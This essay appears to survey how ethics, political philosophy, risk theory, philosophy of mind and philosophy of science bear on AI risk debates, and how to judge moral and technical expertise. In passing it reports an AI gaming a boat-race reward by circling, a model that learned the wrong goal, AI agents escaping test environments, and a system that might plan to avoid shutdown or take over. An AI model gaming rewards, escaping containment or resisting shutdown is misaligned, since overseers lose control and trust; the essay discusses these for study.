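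Consequentialists judge an act by its results, and on these numbers waiting looks bad. Compared with releasing the chatbot today and never fixing it, waiting leads to a net 975 more deaths in the first six months and 50 fewer each year after that, so it would take twenty years for the death tolls to be equal. Releasing it today and fixing it in six months would save more lives than either.

Deontologists judge an act by duties and rights. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes rights as claims that individuals hold against the group, which a large enough benefit to other people doesn't simply cancel. A deontologist therefore wants to know who the 50 are. If they are users who read a clear warning, the chatbot resembles a medicine with a rare side effect. If they are strangers whom a few users poison with the chatbot's help, they never agreed to the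 risk and got nothing in return. The deontologist may judge these two cases differently even though the totals are the same.

Virtue ethicists ask what an honest and careful developer would do, and how releasing the chatbot would affect the character of the people involved. Developers who get used to 50 deaths because the total looks good may be just as calm about the next 500. According to *Shannon Vallor's Technomoral Virtues*, Vallor favours this approach for new technology because fixed rules can't keep up with it and nobody can foresee enough to calculate the results. But "be careful and honest" doesn't tell the company which month to release the chatbot. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a survey of alignment research, lists this lack of specific guidance among the weaknesses that scholars see in virtue ethics.

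Utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics often agree on what to do and differ only on why. When somebody plainly needs help, the utilitarian points to well-being, the deontologist to a moral rule and the virtue ethicist to benevolence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) explains. So a panel gains little by applying each theory in turn. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine calls sorting AI questions by these three theories a "catastrophically appalling strategy". It objects partly that consequentialists care only about the best outcome, and so can't say whether it matters that a machine made a decision instead of a person. That is a little unfair, since consequentialists can count the effects of leaving decisions to machines. But they can't hold that who decides matters in itself, and many people think it does.

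Without normative ethics, a speaker may say "the benefits outweigh the harms" and consider the matter settled, even though that claim relies on a moral theory as well as a calculation. An absolute ban on endangering others is also inadequate. If people have a right not to be killed, they might also have a right not to have their risk of death raised at all, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) points out that this would forbid driving through any town where people live. Nobody has found a convincing threshold at which a risk becomes large enough to violate a right.

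Engineers can't put these disputes off. Some hope to build a controllable system first and give it the right values afterwards, but Gabriel doubts that the two jobs are so separate. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, which is a lot like a utilitarian maximising happiness. It is less obvious how to train such a system to respect a right that no amount of reward may override. Gabriel wrote before chatbots could discuss moral reasons fluently. It is now much easier to state a rule to a machine, but getting the machine to follow it is still a separate problem.

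### Political philosophy

Even if a company answers all these questions correctly, it still has to justify acting on its answers when other people will bear the consequences. Political philosophers study who is entitled to decide for whom, which in the AI debate includes who may impose a risk on everyone.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Häggström objects that while the driver at least asks his passengers, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking with GPT-5, which was then about to come out.

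Getting everyone's informed consent to a new technology is hard. In medicine, informed consent means that each patient can refuse. If each of eight billion people could veto a new technology, nobody would ever build one, but without the power to refuse, they haven't consented in the medical sense. Häggström therefore settles for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know enough to judge it.

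The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers another solution, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. He argues that everyone has a provisional right not to be put at risk by others, but society may override it if the risk belongs to a fair system that works to that person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another, but all of them get to drive. A company that builds superintelligence imposes a risk that almost nobody can impose in return, so on Hansson's view it would owe the rest of the world at least a fair share of the benefits.

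Douglas et al. (2025) suggest asking, in such cases, who decides on a risk, who benefits from it and who is exposed to it. A problem arises when people are exposed to a decision in which they have no say, which political philosophers call domination. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, found a similar division of roles. The experts thought that nearly every sector of society was vulnerable, but they gave most of the responsibility to AI developers and to governments and other rule-makers. Aviation and medicines have the same division, but strict standards and liability laws protect the public there, while such protections for AI are still new or missing.

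#### Gabriel's argument about alignment

The question of who decides comes up again when engineers choose what an AI system should aim at. Gabriel considers the possible aims, starting with serving a single user. A system that follows instructions literally may repeat the mistake of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. In a boat-racing video game, one AI system learned to raise its score by driving in circles and never finished the race. A system that does what its user intends will help a user who intends harm. If it infers preferences from behaviour, it will treat an addict's cravings as preferences, and it will offer little to people who have learned to expect little. More information doesn't solve this, because a well-informed person can still be cruel. Serving the user's real interests isn't enough either, because stealing may be in the user's interest. The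 system therefore also needs moral principles, which somebody has to choose.

Gabriel looks for fair principles to build into AI, rather than the true moral theory, for two reasons. First, each of the leading theories either has consequences that hardly anyone can accept or leaves too much open. Second, someone who did find the true theory couldn't prove it to everybody else, because reasonable people look at the same evidence and still disagree about how to live. The political philosopher John Rawls called this "the fact of reasonable pluralism". Building one theory into powerful AI would therefore mean imposing it on people who reject it.

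Gabriel argues that engineers can only align a system with people's beliefs about value, and that those beliefs exist whether or not morality is objective. This answers the claim, made in most public debates, that alignment is impossible because morality is subjective.

He considers three ways to find fair principles. One is to use what people already agree on. Human rights are the best candidate, because African, Islamic, Confucian and Western thinkers all support them for their own reasons. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies this approach to extinction, starting from the right to life. But rights not to be harmed don't settle most of an AI system's choices, and rights to be given something, such as health care, have less support around the world.

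In Rawls's thought experiment, the veil of ignorance, people choose principles without knowing who they will be or what they will believe, so nobody can choose rules that favour themselves. Gabriel expects them to choose safety and, more tentatively, human control and special concern for the worst-off.

The last way is to add up everyone's views, for example by voting, but this runs into a mathematical problem. Say Ann ranks safety above privacy and privacy above free access. Ben ranks privacy first, then access, then safety. Carla ranks access first, then safety, then privacy. Two of them put safety above privacy, two put privacy above access, and two put access above safety, so the majority's ranking is circular. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings avoids all such problems. Gabriel also considers a democratic version, in which people discuss and vote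 on a few high-level principles instead of having a machine continually add up their preferences.

The weakest part of Gabriel's argument is its assumption that people are free and equal, which is itself a moral view, though a popular one. Even those who share it may not reach the democratic result he hopes for. Porter and Gibbons argue in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* that people behind the veil would care so much about avoiding extinction that they might not insist on democracy, since it is doubtful that democracy always keeps the risk lowest. But their argument needs another system that reliably does better, and there is no obvious one in history.

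Companies are far from Gabriel's ideal. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) finds that, with few exceptions, current methods give the public no meaningful part in choosing a system's values. Some researchers propose that an AI system should imagine the objections of the people it affects and answer them in advance, but *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) notes that language models don't yet simulate people well enough to do this on contested moral questions. Gabriel now argues, in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), that the common goal of a "helpful, honest and harmless" assistant is incomplete. For example, when a landlord asks a chatbot for help with an eviction letter, helping the landlord may harm the tenant.

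### The ethics of risk and of future people

Expected value is the basic tool for judging how bad a small chance of the worst outcome is. It is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. With 8 billion people alive, a 1% risk of extinction means 80 million expected deaths. This figure is an average rather than a prediction, since in this example either everyone dies or nobody does. A committee can use it to compare this risk with others.

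Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority of our time. When assessing the harm of extinction, longtermists also count the people who would have lived if humanity had survived. Nick Bostrom's cautious estimate is that 10^16 people could live on Earth in the future, or 1.25 million for every person alive today.

| Risk of extinction | Expected deaths, people alive now | Expected loss of future lives |
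|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 8,000 | 10 billion |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 10 trillion |
| 1% | 80 million | 100 trillion |
| 10% | 800 million | 1,000 trillion |

Häggström thinks longtermism has a lot going for it, but he has come to see it as an "impractical detour" in arguments about AI. He asks why anyone should argue about people a million years from now if AI threatens to kill everyone by 2030.

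Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make the same case with the cost-benefit analysis that governments already use. They start from published estimates of the risks over the next hundred years: 10% for an AI disaster, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for nuclear war. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, so the chance of at least one is about 17%. Spread evenly over the century, that is 1.85% per decade. They assume that such a catastrophe would kill at least five billion of the world's nine billion people. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. More than half of this result comes from the AI estimate, which they call the most speculative. Without it, the same steps give about 0.45%, still several times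 the risk from cars.

Shulman and Thornley also warn that the longtermist argument would justify too much. If 10^16 future lives are at stake, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion is worth 10 million lives. A government following this reasoning would have to accept enormous suffering now for reductions in risk that nobody could measure, and voters would never accept that. Many people also reject the premise, because they don't think somebody who never exists has lost anything.

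Someone could treat extinction as worse than the middle column suggests even without mentioning the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected deaths are 0.001 and 0.0005, so the calculation favours the second gamble. Many sensible people would choose the first because they especially want to avoid large disasters.

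Longtermism does change how much it is worth giving up to reduce the risk of extinction. Imagine that fast AI development would save 100 million people now alive from disease, at a 1% risk of extinction. If we count only present people, this benefit is larger than the 80 million expected deaths, but if we also count future people, it is tiny compared with a loss of 100 trillion lives. Longtermists also have a reason to fund refuges that could help civilisation to recover, even if these would save few people today. So longtermism may well explain why two people who fear extinction equally disagree about a pause, but it is wrong to tell someone that they fear extinction only because they are a longtermist.

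The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept in exchange for advanced AI. He puts his own at 2%, reasoning that AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carries a 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases is 0.98^35, or just under one half.

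#### Should tiny probabilities count?

Maximizing expected value leads to strange results when the probabilities are very small. *Tiny probabilities of great value* describes a devil who offers a person with one year to live ten happy years instead, with a 99.9% chance of success and immediate death otherwise. He then offers a hundred years for another 0.1% cut in the chance of success. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of surviving the night.

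"Fanaticism" is philosophers' term for the willingness to follow such reasoning even when the probabilities are tiny. Critics say that longtermists are fanatics in this sense, because a large enough future can make any probability, however small, outweigh the needs of living people. On Bostrom's most generous estimates, which include colonies in other galaxies, even a risk of one in 10^30 comes to trillions of expected deaths. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* defends the common-sense refusal to give up a sure good for something that almost certainly won't work.

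Refusing also has a drawback, because the person in the story must turn down some trade that would multiply the reward by ten for almost no extra risk. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must give up either a weak principle about such trade-offs or the principle that if A is better than B, and B better than C, then A is better than C. He would rather accept fanaticism. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, takes a middle position. He argues that it can be rational to hold any of a range of attitudes to extreme risks, and that only the most sweeping versions of either view are ruled out.

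Much of the AI debate doesn't depend on who wins this argument. It isn't fanatical to refuse to board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing, and many people who worry about AI think the risk is at least that high. Someone who believes the risk is one in a billion should dispute that estimate, which doesn't require decision theory.

The objection is stronger against claims about what a single action achieves. One researcher's career or one grant may change the risk by far less than a millionth. A government could do more. If it cut a 5% risk to 4.999%, it would save 80,000 people in expectation, and someone who ignores very unlikely outcomes would still have to count that, because a 5% chance of catastrophe isn't very unlikely. But nobody can measure a change so small, so the figure of 80,000 would rest on guesswork.

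### Philosophy of mind

When engineers say that a model "wants" or "knows" something, many listeners take this as a claim about its inner life. Philosophers of mind distinguish what a system does from what, if anything, it experiences. This distinction shows which objections affect the risk argument.

In Häggström's version of that argument, people can build a machine far better than themselves at the skills needed to take over the world, they can do so fairly soon, and the machine may put its own goals ahead of human welfare unless somebody makes sure it doesn't. None of these claims involves consciousness. The definition of intelligence Gabriel uses also leaves out consciousness and covers only how well an agent achieves goals in many environments.

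The argument assumes that AI systems will have goals, but only in a modest sense. Shulman and Thornley describe a model that researchers trained to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the stage. When the researchers moved the coin, the model still ran to the right. We can predict this behaviour by saying that its goal was to go right, without supposing that it longed for anything. But this model wouldn't have tried to stop anyone from switching it off. To do that, a system must be able to work out that being switched off would prevent it from reaching its goal, and plan around it. Sceptics therefore challenge a step the argument depends on if they doubt that AI systems will form stable, long-range goals, but not if they only deny that these systems will ever feel anything.

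Understanding is a trickier case. The philosopher John Searle used the name "strong AI" for the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands, and he rejected that claim. Bender's view that language models never get beyond the form of text belongs to the same dispute. It helps to ask such critics what a model will fail to do. They may predict that it will break down on unfamiliar problems, which testers can check, and a model that did so would be less dangerous. If they say instead that it may do everything a person can and still not understand, then its lack of understanding would not stop it from outwitting people.

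Consciousness matters far more for moral status, the question of whether people can wrong the system itself. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if developers create AI systems that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to keep them safe while treating them decently. It would be a serious wrong to confine a person or alter their desires so that they enjoy obeying, and safety researchers want to do something similar to machines.

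*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn, 2026) reports signs of this conflict in experiments. Training a model to submit to human authority reduced the existential risk it posed, but worked against the attitudes that an Aristotelian would expect to be good for the model. It also made it easier for a user to talk the model into unsafe behaviour, presumably because an obedient model obeys bad people too. The concern about well-being matters only if a model can have well-being, which nobody knows how to test.

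### Philosophy of science

Nobody has observed a superintelligence, and if the worst predictions are right, nobody will survive to record the outcome. People have reached their conclusions about its dangers mostly by reasoning, which makes many scientists uneasy. Philosophers of science study when such conclusions deserve belief.

Scientists have acted on theory alone before, even when a mistake could have been catastrophic. Ahead of the first nuclear test in July 1945, some physicists wondered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Three of them calculated that this was very unlikely, but as Häggström recounts, they ended their report by admitting "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" and calling for further work. The test went ahead and the theory proved right, which is a reason not to dismiss an argument just because it has no observed cases behind it. But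 the physicists were applying equations that had survived many experiments, while the theory of how superintelligent agents behave has no such record.

Putting a probability on each step of an argument, given that the earlier steps are true, helps show where people disagree. The 10% estimate for AI that Shulman and Thornley use comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who multiplied a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 by a 20% chance that it then leads to existential catastrophe. AI has advanced so quickly since he published this in 2020 that many people would now raise the first number. If two people both put it near 100%, but one keeps the 20% and the other lowers it to 1%, they get total risks of about 20% and 1%, and their disagreement is about how likely human-level AI is to lead to catastrophe.

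A long chain of reasoning is weaker than it feels. Five steps that are each 90% likely give a conclusion that is only 59% likely. The opposite mistake is to multiply the probabilities as if the steps were independent. Three safety valves may each fail once in a thousand times, but one fire can destroy all of them, so the chance that they all fail is higher than one in a billion. A company that relies on three copies of the same AI model to check each other's work has the same problem, because one flaw can affect all three.

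It also helps to look for steps that can be tested today. The model that ran past its coin is evidence that training can instil the wrong goal, and the AI agents that broke out of test environments in 2026 are evidence that developers can't always contain their systems. Neither shows that an AI system could defeat all of humanity, a step that still depends on theory.

How much evidence is enough depends on what it is for. Scientists set a high bar for accepting a new effect because they would rather miss a real one for a while than accept false ones. An airline, by contrast, will delay a flight over an unconfirmed report of a cracked engine. The precautionary principle in European law similarly allows officials to act on a reasonable scientific suspicion of danger before anyone has proved it. So "there is no scientific proof that AI will kill us" is true, but it doesn't settle whether to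 regulate AI. Equally, a campaigner who has enough evidence to justify precautions shouldn't present it as an established scientific finding.

The table below matches questions that often come up in debates to the branches that deal with them.

| Question | Branch |
|---|---|
| Do the lives this system saves justify the deaths it causes? | Normative ethics |
| Whose values should an AI system follow? | Political philosophy |
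| May a company take a 1% chance with everyone's lives? | Political philosophy and ethics of risk |
| Do people who may never be born count? | Ethics of future people |
| Should a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster guide policy? | Ethics of risk |
| Can a program that predicts text want anything? | Philosophy of mind |
| Would it be wrong to switch it off? | Philosophy of mind, then normative ethics |
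| Why believe in a danger that nobody has observed? | Philosophy of science |
| How likely is a catastrophe by 2035? | None of these: ask a forecaster |

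## Testing a claim to moral or technical expertise

Assigning a question to the right branch of philosophy doesn't show that anyone in that branch deserves to be believed. A panel has good reason to side with an engineer over an audience member about a model's error rate, but it is much less clear whom to trust when a moral philosopher and the same audience member disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Philosophers have argued about this for more than fifty years.

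### Are there moral experts?

In the mid-twentieth century, several leading British philosophers denied that moral philosophers had special moral expertise. A. J. Ayer held that moral judgements express attitudes and can't be true or false, so people who looked to philosophers for guidance were making a mistake. C. D. Broad compared ethical theory to the mathematics of a golf ball's flight, which doesn't teach anyone to play golf. *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism* (Singer, 2015) describes how moral philosophy has since moved away from these views.

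Peter Singer, best known for his work on animals and global poverty, helped to shift the debate about moral expertise with a short article, *Moral Experts* (1972). He starts with cases in which good intentions aren't enough. If a wealthy man overpays you, you may have to choose between telling him and giving the money to famine relief, and caring about both honesty and charity doesn't settle which to do. Someone deciding whether to eat meat needs facts about animal suffering, farming, health and the food supply. They then have to decide which facts matter, combine them with their moral views, and make sure that a liking for meat isn't biasing their reasoning. Singer concludes that someone who knows moral concepts and arguments, and has plenty of time to gather information and think, will reach a "soundly based conclusion" more often than someone without these advantages.

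Calling a conclusion "soundly based" can mean that the reasoning behind it is good or that the conclusion is true. A person can reason flawlessly from a false premise, so good reasoning doesn't guarantee a true conclusion.

David Archard argued against Singer's view in 2011. He said moral philosophy rests on common-sense morality, the ordinary rules against lying, cruelty and so on that everyone already uses, so philosophers can hardly claim moral knowledge that the public lacks. He also thought philosophers shouldn't want other people to defer to them, because deference fits badly with personal autonomy and democracy. *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts!* (Gordon, 2014) rejects Archard's main argument.

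Singer's later work partly answers Archard by arguing that common sense contradicts itself. Most people think it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, but most of them don't condemn people who fail to save a child abroad at a similar cost. Both beliefs are common sense, so appealing to common sense can't settle which one to drop. But as Singer admits, exposing the conflict only gives people a choice, and they could resolve it by deciding that it's fine to let the child in the pond drown. The example shows that philosophers are good at finding contradictions, but not that they are good at resolving them.

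The philosopher Julia Driver separates three abilities that people in this argument tend to confuse: judging moral questions correctly, analysing them well, and behaving well. Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023) use her distinction in *Artificial moral experts*. Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce argue in *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents* that someone may be good at giving moral guidance and bad at living by it, or the reverse. Analysis matters most in a debate, but a company choosing somebody to run its safety team should care at least as much about conduct, because that person may have to report bad news to the people who pay them.

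Sceptics also point out that philosophers disagree and that morality may not be objective. Rodríguez-López and Rueda reply that people rank film critics without believing in objective facts about films, and that patients who hear conflicting advice ask a third doctor instead of giving up on medicine. The comparison with critics works fairly well, but the one with doctors is weaker because whether patients recover shows, over time, which doctors to trust.

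### How philosophers rate themselves and how they perform

In *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, Niv and Sulitzeanu-Kenan surveyed 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries. The vast majority believed in moral expertise and thought that philosophical training helps people acquire it. Bina and colleagues report that almost 40% credited philosophers only with better analysis of moral questions, while almost 50% also credited them with better knowledge of the right thing to do. The respondents were judging their own profession, so their answers are weak evidence that philosophers have moral expertise.

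Philosophers who sit on research ethics committees sound more modest. Those interviewed for *Philosophers in research ethics committees* generally agreed that they were in no position to tell the other members what was right or wrong. They said they could contribute particular skills, but weren't sure that only philosophers have them.

Performance is better evidence of expertise than self-assessment. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral puzzles in different orders. The order shifted the philosophers' answers about as much as the other groups', though it should have made no difference.

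The follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, was designed to give any effect of expertise the best chance of appearing. Its participants, 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects, read about a runaway boxcar heading for five people. In the Switch version, someone can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In Push, someone can shove a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path, and in Drop, someone can pull a lever that drops a person into its path. Each participant saw Switch and one of the other two, in random order, and rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral.

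Participants who saw Switch first rated it 3.2 on average (slightly good), while those who saw it second rated it 4.2 (slightly bad). The order affected philosophers' ratings at least as much as other participants'. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two acts as equally good or bad when Switch came first, and 56% when it came second. For the remaining philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The specialists' larger shift may be due to chance, since this comparison included only 99 of them, but it is no evidence that their judgments were steadier.

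Participants then chose between two responses to a disaster. In one case, a disease will kill 800 people unless somebody acts. The safe programme saves 200 of them. The risky one has a 1 in 4 chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody, so on average it also saves 200. Some participants read the same options described by how many people would die. In this case and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when they read about people being saved, and 79% when they read about people dying. For the other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%.

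Schwitzgebel and Cushman made half the participants wait 15 seconds before answering and asked them to think about other ways of describing the case. This group took about twice as long as the rest but was swayed just as much. Philosophers who said they already had stable views, or were experts on these puzzles, did no better.

Schwitzgebel (2015) concludes that such judgements may be too unstable to build theories on. That seems fair for quick verdicts on single cases. But spending a minute or two at a computer is very unlike philosophical work, in which people write a paper over months and colleagues criticise it. Beliefs about general principles were also more stable than verdicts. In 2012, 62% or 46% of philosophers thought it worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect, depending on the order of the puzzles. In the larger study the figures were 59% and 62%,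 a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later tested five ways of slanting a question. By their strict test, philosophers were swayed by one of the five and laypeople by two. The one that swayed philosophers was again whether outcomes were described as lives saved or lives lost. Overall, the difference between the groups was too small to rule out chance.

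Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite earlier research in which philosophers scored higher than other people on short maths problems with a tempting wrong answer. Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, points to evidence that people who have studied philosophy tend to reason better, whether because the subject trains them or because it attracts good reasoners. In Driver's terms, there is decent evidence for superior analysis but poor evidence for superior judgement. A moderator who wants a philosopher's verdict on AI risk could test whether wording changes it by asking about "a 1% chance that everyone dies" and, later, about "a 99% chance that everyone lives".

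### Expertise without authority

If some philosophers do judge better than the rest of us, we still have to decide whether to simply take their word. In 2014 the philosopher David Enoch described a case in which doing so seems right. Whenever a war breaks out, Enoch supports it, and a few weeks later he is ashamed of having done so. His colleague Alon opposes each war from the first day. If a new war starts and Enoch has to vote on funding it, it seems he should vote as Alon would, even though the war looks justified to him at the time.

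Enoch is right to trust Alon. He does so because he has always ended up agreeing with Alon, so the standard for Alon's reliability is Enoch's own considered judgement. Alon has shown that he can stay level-headed when everyone else is caught up in patriotic feeling, but not that he knows moral facts Enoch couldn't work out for himself when calmer. Anyone can check a weather forecast against the weather, whatever they predicted themselves, so we can rely on forecasters without following their methods. Moral advice has no such independent check, so a moral adviser has to give reasons that we can assess for ourselves.

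Many ethics bodies get their authority from rules or governments rather than from expertise. A hospital's ethics committee can stop a study because the rules give it that power, and it would have the same power with no philosopher on it. A government commission on AI has only the influence that ministers allow it. When the European Commission orders a company to withdraw a model, its authority comes from a statute and doesn't depend on anyone believing that its officials are unusually wise.

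Mintz-Woo defines the role of philosophers on this more modest basis. A "Strong Moral Expert" knows the correct moral position and reliably draws the right conclusions from it. A "Weak Moral Expert" knows a range of positions that might be correct and can work out what follows from each. The distinction resembles the one in logic between a sound argument, which is valid and has true premises, and a merely valid one, whose conclusion follows from its premises whether or not they are true. Strong experts may exist, but nobody has a reliable way to identify them. Weak experts are easier to find, and many work in moral philosophy departments.

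Philosophers' job is to show people what they would have to accept under each theory. For example, a voter may think that only people alive today matter. A philosopher can point out that this view would require accepting a 1% risk of extinction if fast AI development saved enough lives. The voter may accept that, or may decide that future people count after all. Philosophers can also check whether the rival theories have the same unwelcome result. If they all do, the result is no reason to reject any one of them.

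Mintz-Woo's advice on roles is useful to anyone filling a panel. A lone philosopher should set out several positions and say where they agree, while a philosopher who can expect opponents may argue for one. He grants that philosophers' values may not match the public's, but he doubts that this matters much, since spelling out a theory's consequences doesn't make it more attractive to people who dislike it. He admits that this is a guess, and the disaster experiment is a reason to be careful about it, because "200 will be saved" and "600 will die" accurately describe the same consequence but lead people to opposite choices. So leaving a panel's moral analysis to one person is risky even if that person says nothing false.

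### Who counts as an AI ethicist?

Frank and Klincewicz argue in *Uses and Abuses of AI Ethics* that the people best placed to do AI ethics have doctoral-level training in moral philosophy, have published in respected venues in that field, and belong to its professional community. They must also know enough about AI to apply their training to it, and they should be able to explain why a problem is about AI at all. For example, the main objection to police software that predicts who will commit crimes would be much the same if the police used a magic eight ball, because the problem may be the practice of predicting who will offend.

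The criterion is a response to the fact that anyone can call themselves an AI ethicist. Frank and Klincewicz complain that computer scientists, businesspeople and even celebrities have done so. As long as the title requires no particular expertise, a company can give it to a publicist.

Frank and Klincewicz also see a danger in their own proposal. More than 80% of people who earn philosophy doctorates in the United States are white, and the people whom predictive policing harms most may have no route into the profession. To address this, they want affected communities to be part of the conversation, but they keep their criterion, so those communities would be heard but not counted as experts. The criterion would also have denied expert status to the Cumbrian sheep farmers, who knew things about their land that the government's scientists didn't.

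The criterion also excludes most of the people journalists call AI ethicists. Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist and Emily Bender is a linguist. Gebru and Buolamwini's study of face-analysis products depended on measuring error rates, and a doctorate in moral philosophy would have been little help with that. In Ratti's scheme, Frank and Klincewicz describe the right person for "ethics and AI", which involves judging a system from outside, but the wrong person for "ethics in AI", where the main contribution is technical.

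Another problem is that an organiser can look up only the easier half of the test. Anyone can check whether a speaker has a doctorate, but Frank and Klincewicz don't say how much a philosopher has to know about AI, and they concede that learning enough is especially hard. An organiser could ask a candidate to explain why the two fairness measures in the COMPAS dispute conflict. A philosopher who can't follow that dispute shouldn't advise a court on it, however good their publications.

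### What a layperson can check

Most listeners can't test a claimed expert even that far. In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson could reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other, and identified five sources of evidence.

Laypeople can use five kinds of evidence to test a claim to expertise. The first is the argument itself. Laypeople often can't judge an expert's premises, but they can notice when one speaker keeps answering objections and the other keeps changing the subject. This evidence is weak because it favors skilled debaters. The second is the speaker's credentials and reputation among other specialists, which are most useful in fields with a solid record. The third is whether the speaker has interests or biases that might distort the answer, such as shares in an AI company. People most often misread the last two, which are agreement among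 experts and the speaker's past record.

These tests suit technical claims better than moral ones. Bina and colleagues point out that the usual signs of expertise presuppose some agreement about what counts as success, and in ethics there often isn't any. They think it is more promising to check how a person reasons, and describe a list of six capacities by G. Owen Schaefer and Julian Savulescu. According to the list, good moral judges are logically consistent, understand moral concepts, get their facts right, revise their opinions, understand other people's situations and avoid bias. A listener can check several of these during a debate. For example, a speaker is being inconsistent if they say that nobody may gamble with other people's lives and then defend a company they favour for doing so.

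#### When agreement counts

Suppose a listener is undecided about some claim, so the odds are 1 to 1. An expert endorses it, and experts of this quality are four times as likely to endorse a true claim as a false one. The odds are now 4 to 1 in favour, or 80%. If a second expert, just as good, reaches the same view independently, the odds rise to 16 to 1 (4 × 4), or about 94%.

If the second expert repeats whatever the first one says, they would have agreed whether the claim was true or false. Their agreement, or that of a hundred more people like them, therefore doesn't change the odds that the claim is true.

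Most real cases fall in between. Suppose good experts endorse 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and the second expert copies the first expert half the time. Once the first has endorsed a claim, the second will endorse it 90% of the time if it's true (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) and 60% of the time if it's false (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). Dividing 90 by 60 gives 1.5, so the second endorsement raises the odds that the claim is true from 4:1 to only 6:1.

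| Who endorses the claim | Odds in favour | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| One expert and an echo | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| One expert and someone who copies half the time | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Two independent experts | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| One expert for, an equally good one against | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI systems had about 34,000 signatures when Frank and Klincewicz wrote. Those signatures don't represent 34,000 separate investigations, since many signatories had probably read the same few arguments. Engineers who dismiss the danger because everyone at their company does aren't judging independently either. Experts can know each other and still be independent. A former student's agreement with a professor adds weight if the student would have spoken up had the professor made a mistake.

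#### Experts outside their field

Credentials also mislead when people judge questions outside their own field as if they were experts. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne called this "epistemic trespassing" in a 2019 article. His examples include the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and then insisted, against the medical evidence, that large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer.

Trespassers may lack the other field's evidence or skills, and they will find this hard to notice, because seeing what one is missing takes some knowledge of the field. Ballantyne thinks trespassing is sometimes justified, because the other field may have nothing relevant to offer, the trespasser's own field may already settle the question, or the trespasser's skills may transfer. But he wants evidence that one of these conditions holds, and psychologists have found that skills transfer between fields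 less often than people expect.

Many important questions need evidence and skills from several fields. "Will AI cause a catastrophe?", for example, involves computer science, forecasting, security, politics and philosophy, so anyone who answers it alone is making some judgments outside their expertise. People can still speak about such questions, but a moderator can ask which part of a speaker's answer comes from their own work and whom they consulted about the rest.

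### Track records

Laypeople can assess someone's dated, checkable predictions even if they do not understand the subject. The largest test of this kind for AI and other global dangers is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. The organisers rewarded participants for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

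By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that superforecasters and experts working in their own fields did about equally well. The most accurate group beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them in about the bottom 3% of participants, so both kinds of expertise are real.

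Individual forecasters were no more accurate than someone who simply assumed that nothing would change, or that current trends would continue. Taking the median of all their forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, as expected when people make different mistakes.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

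| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
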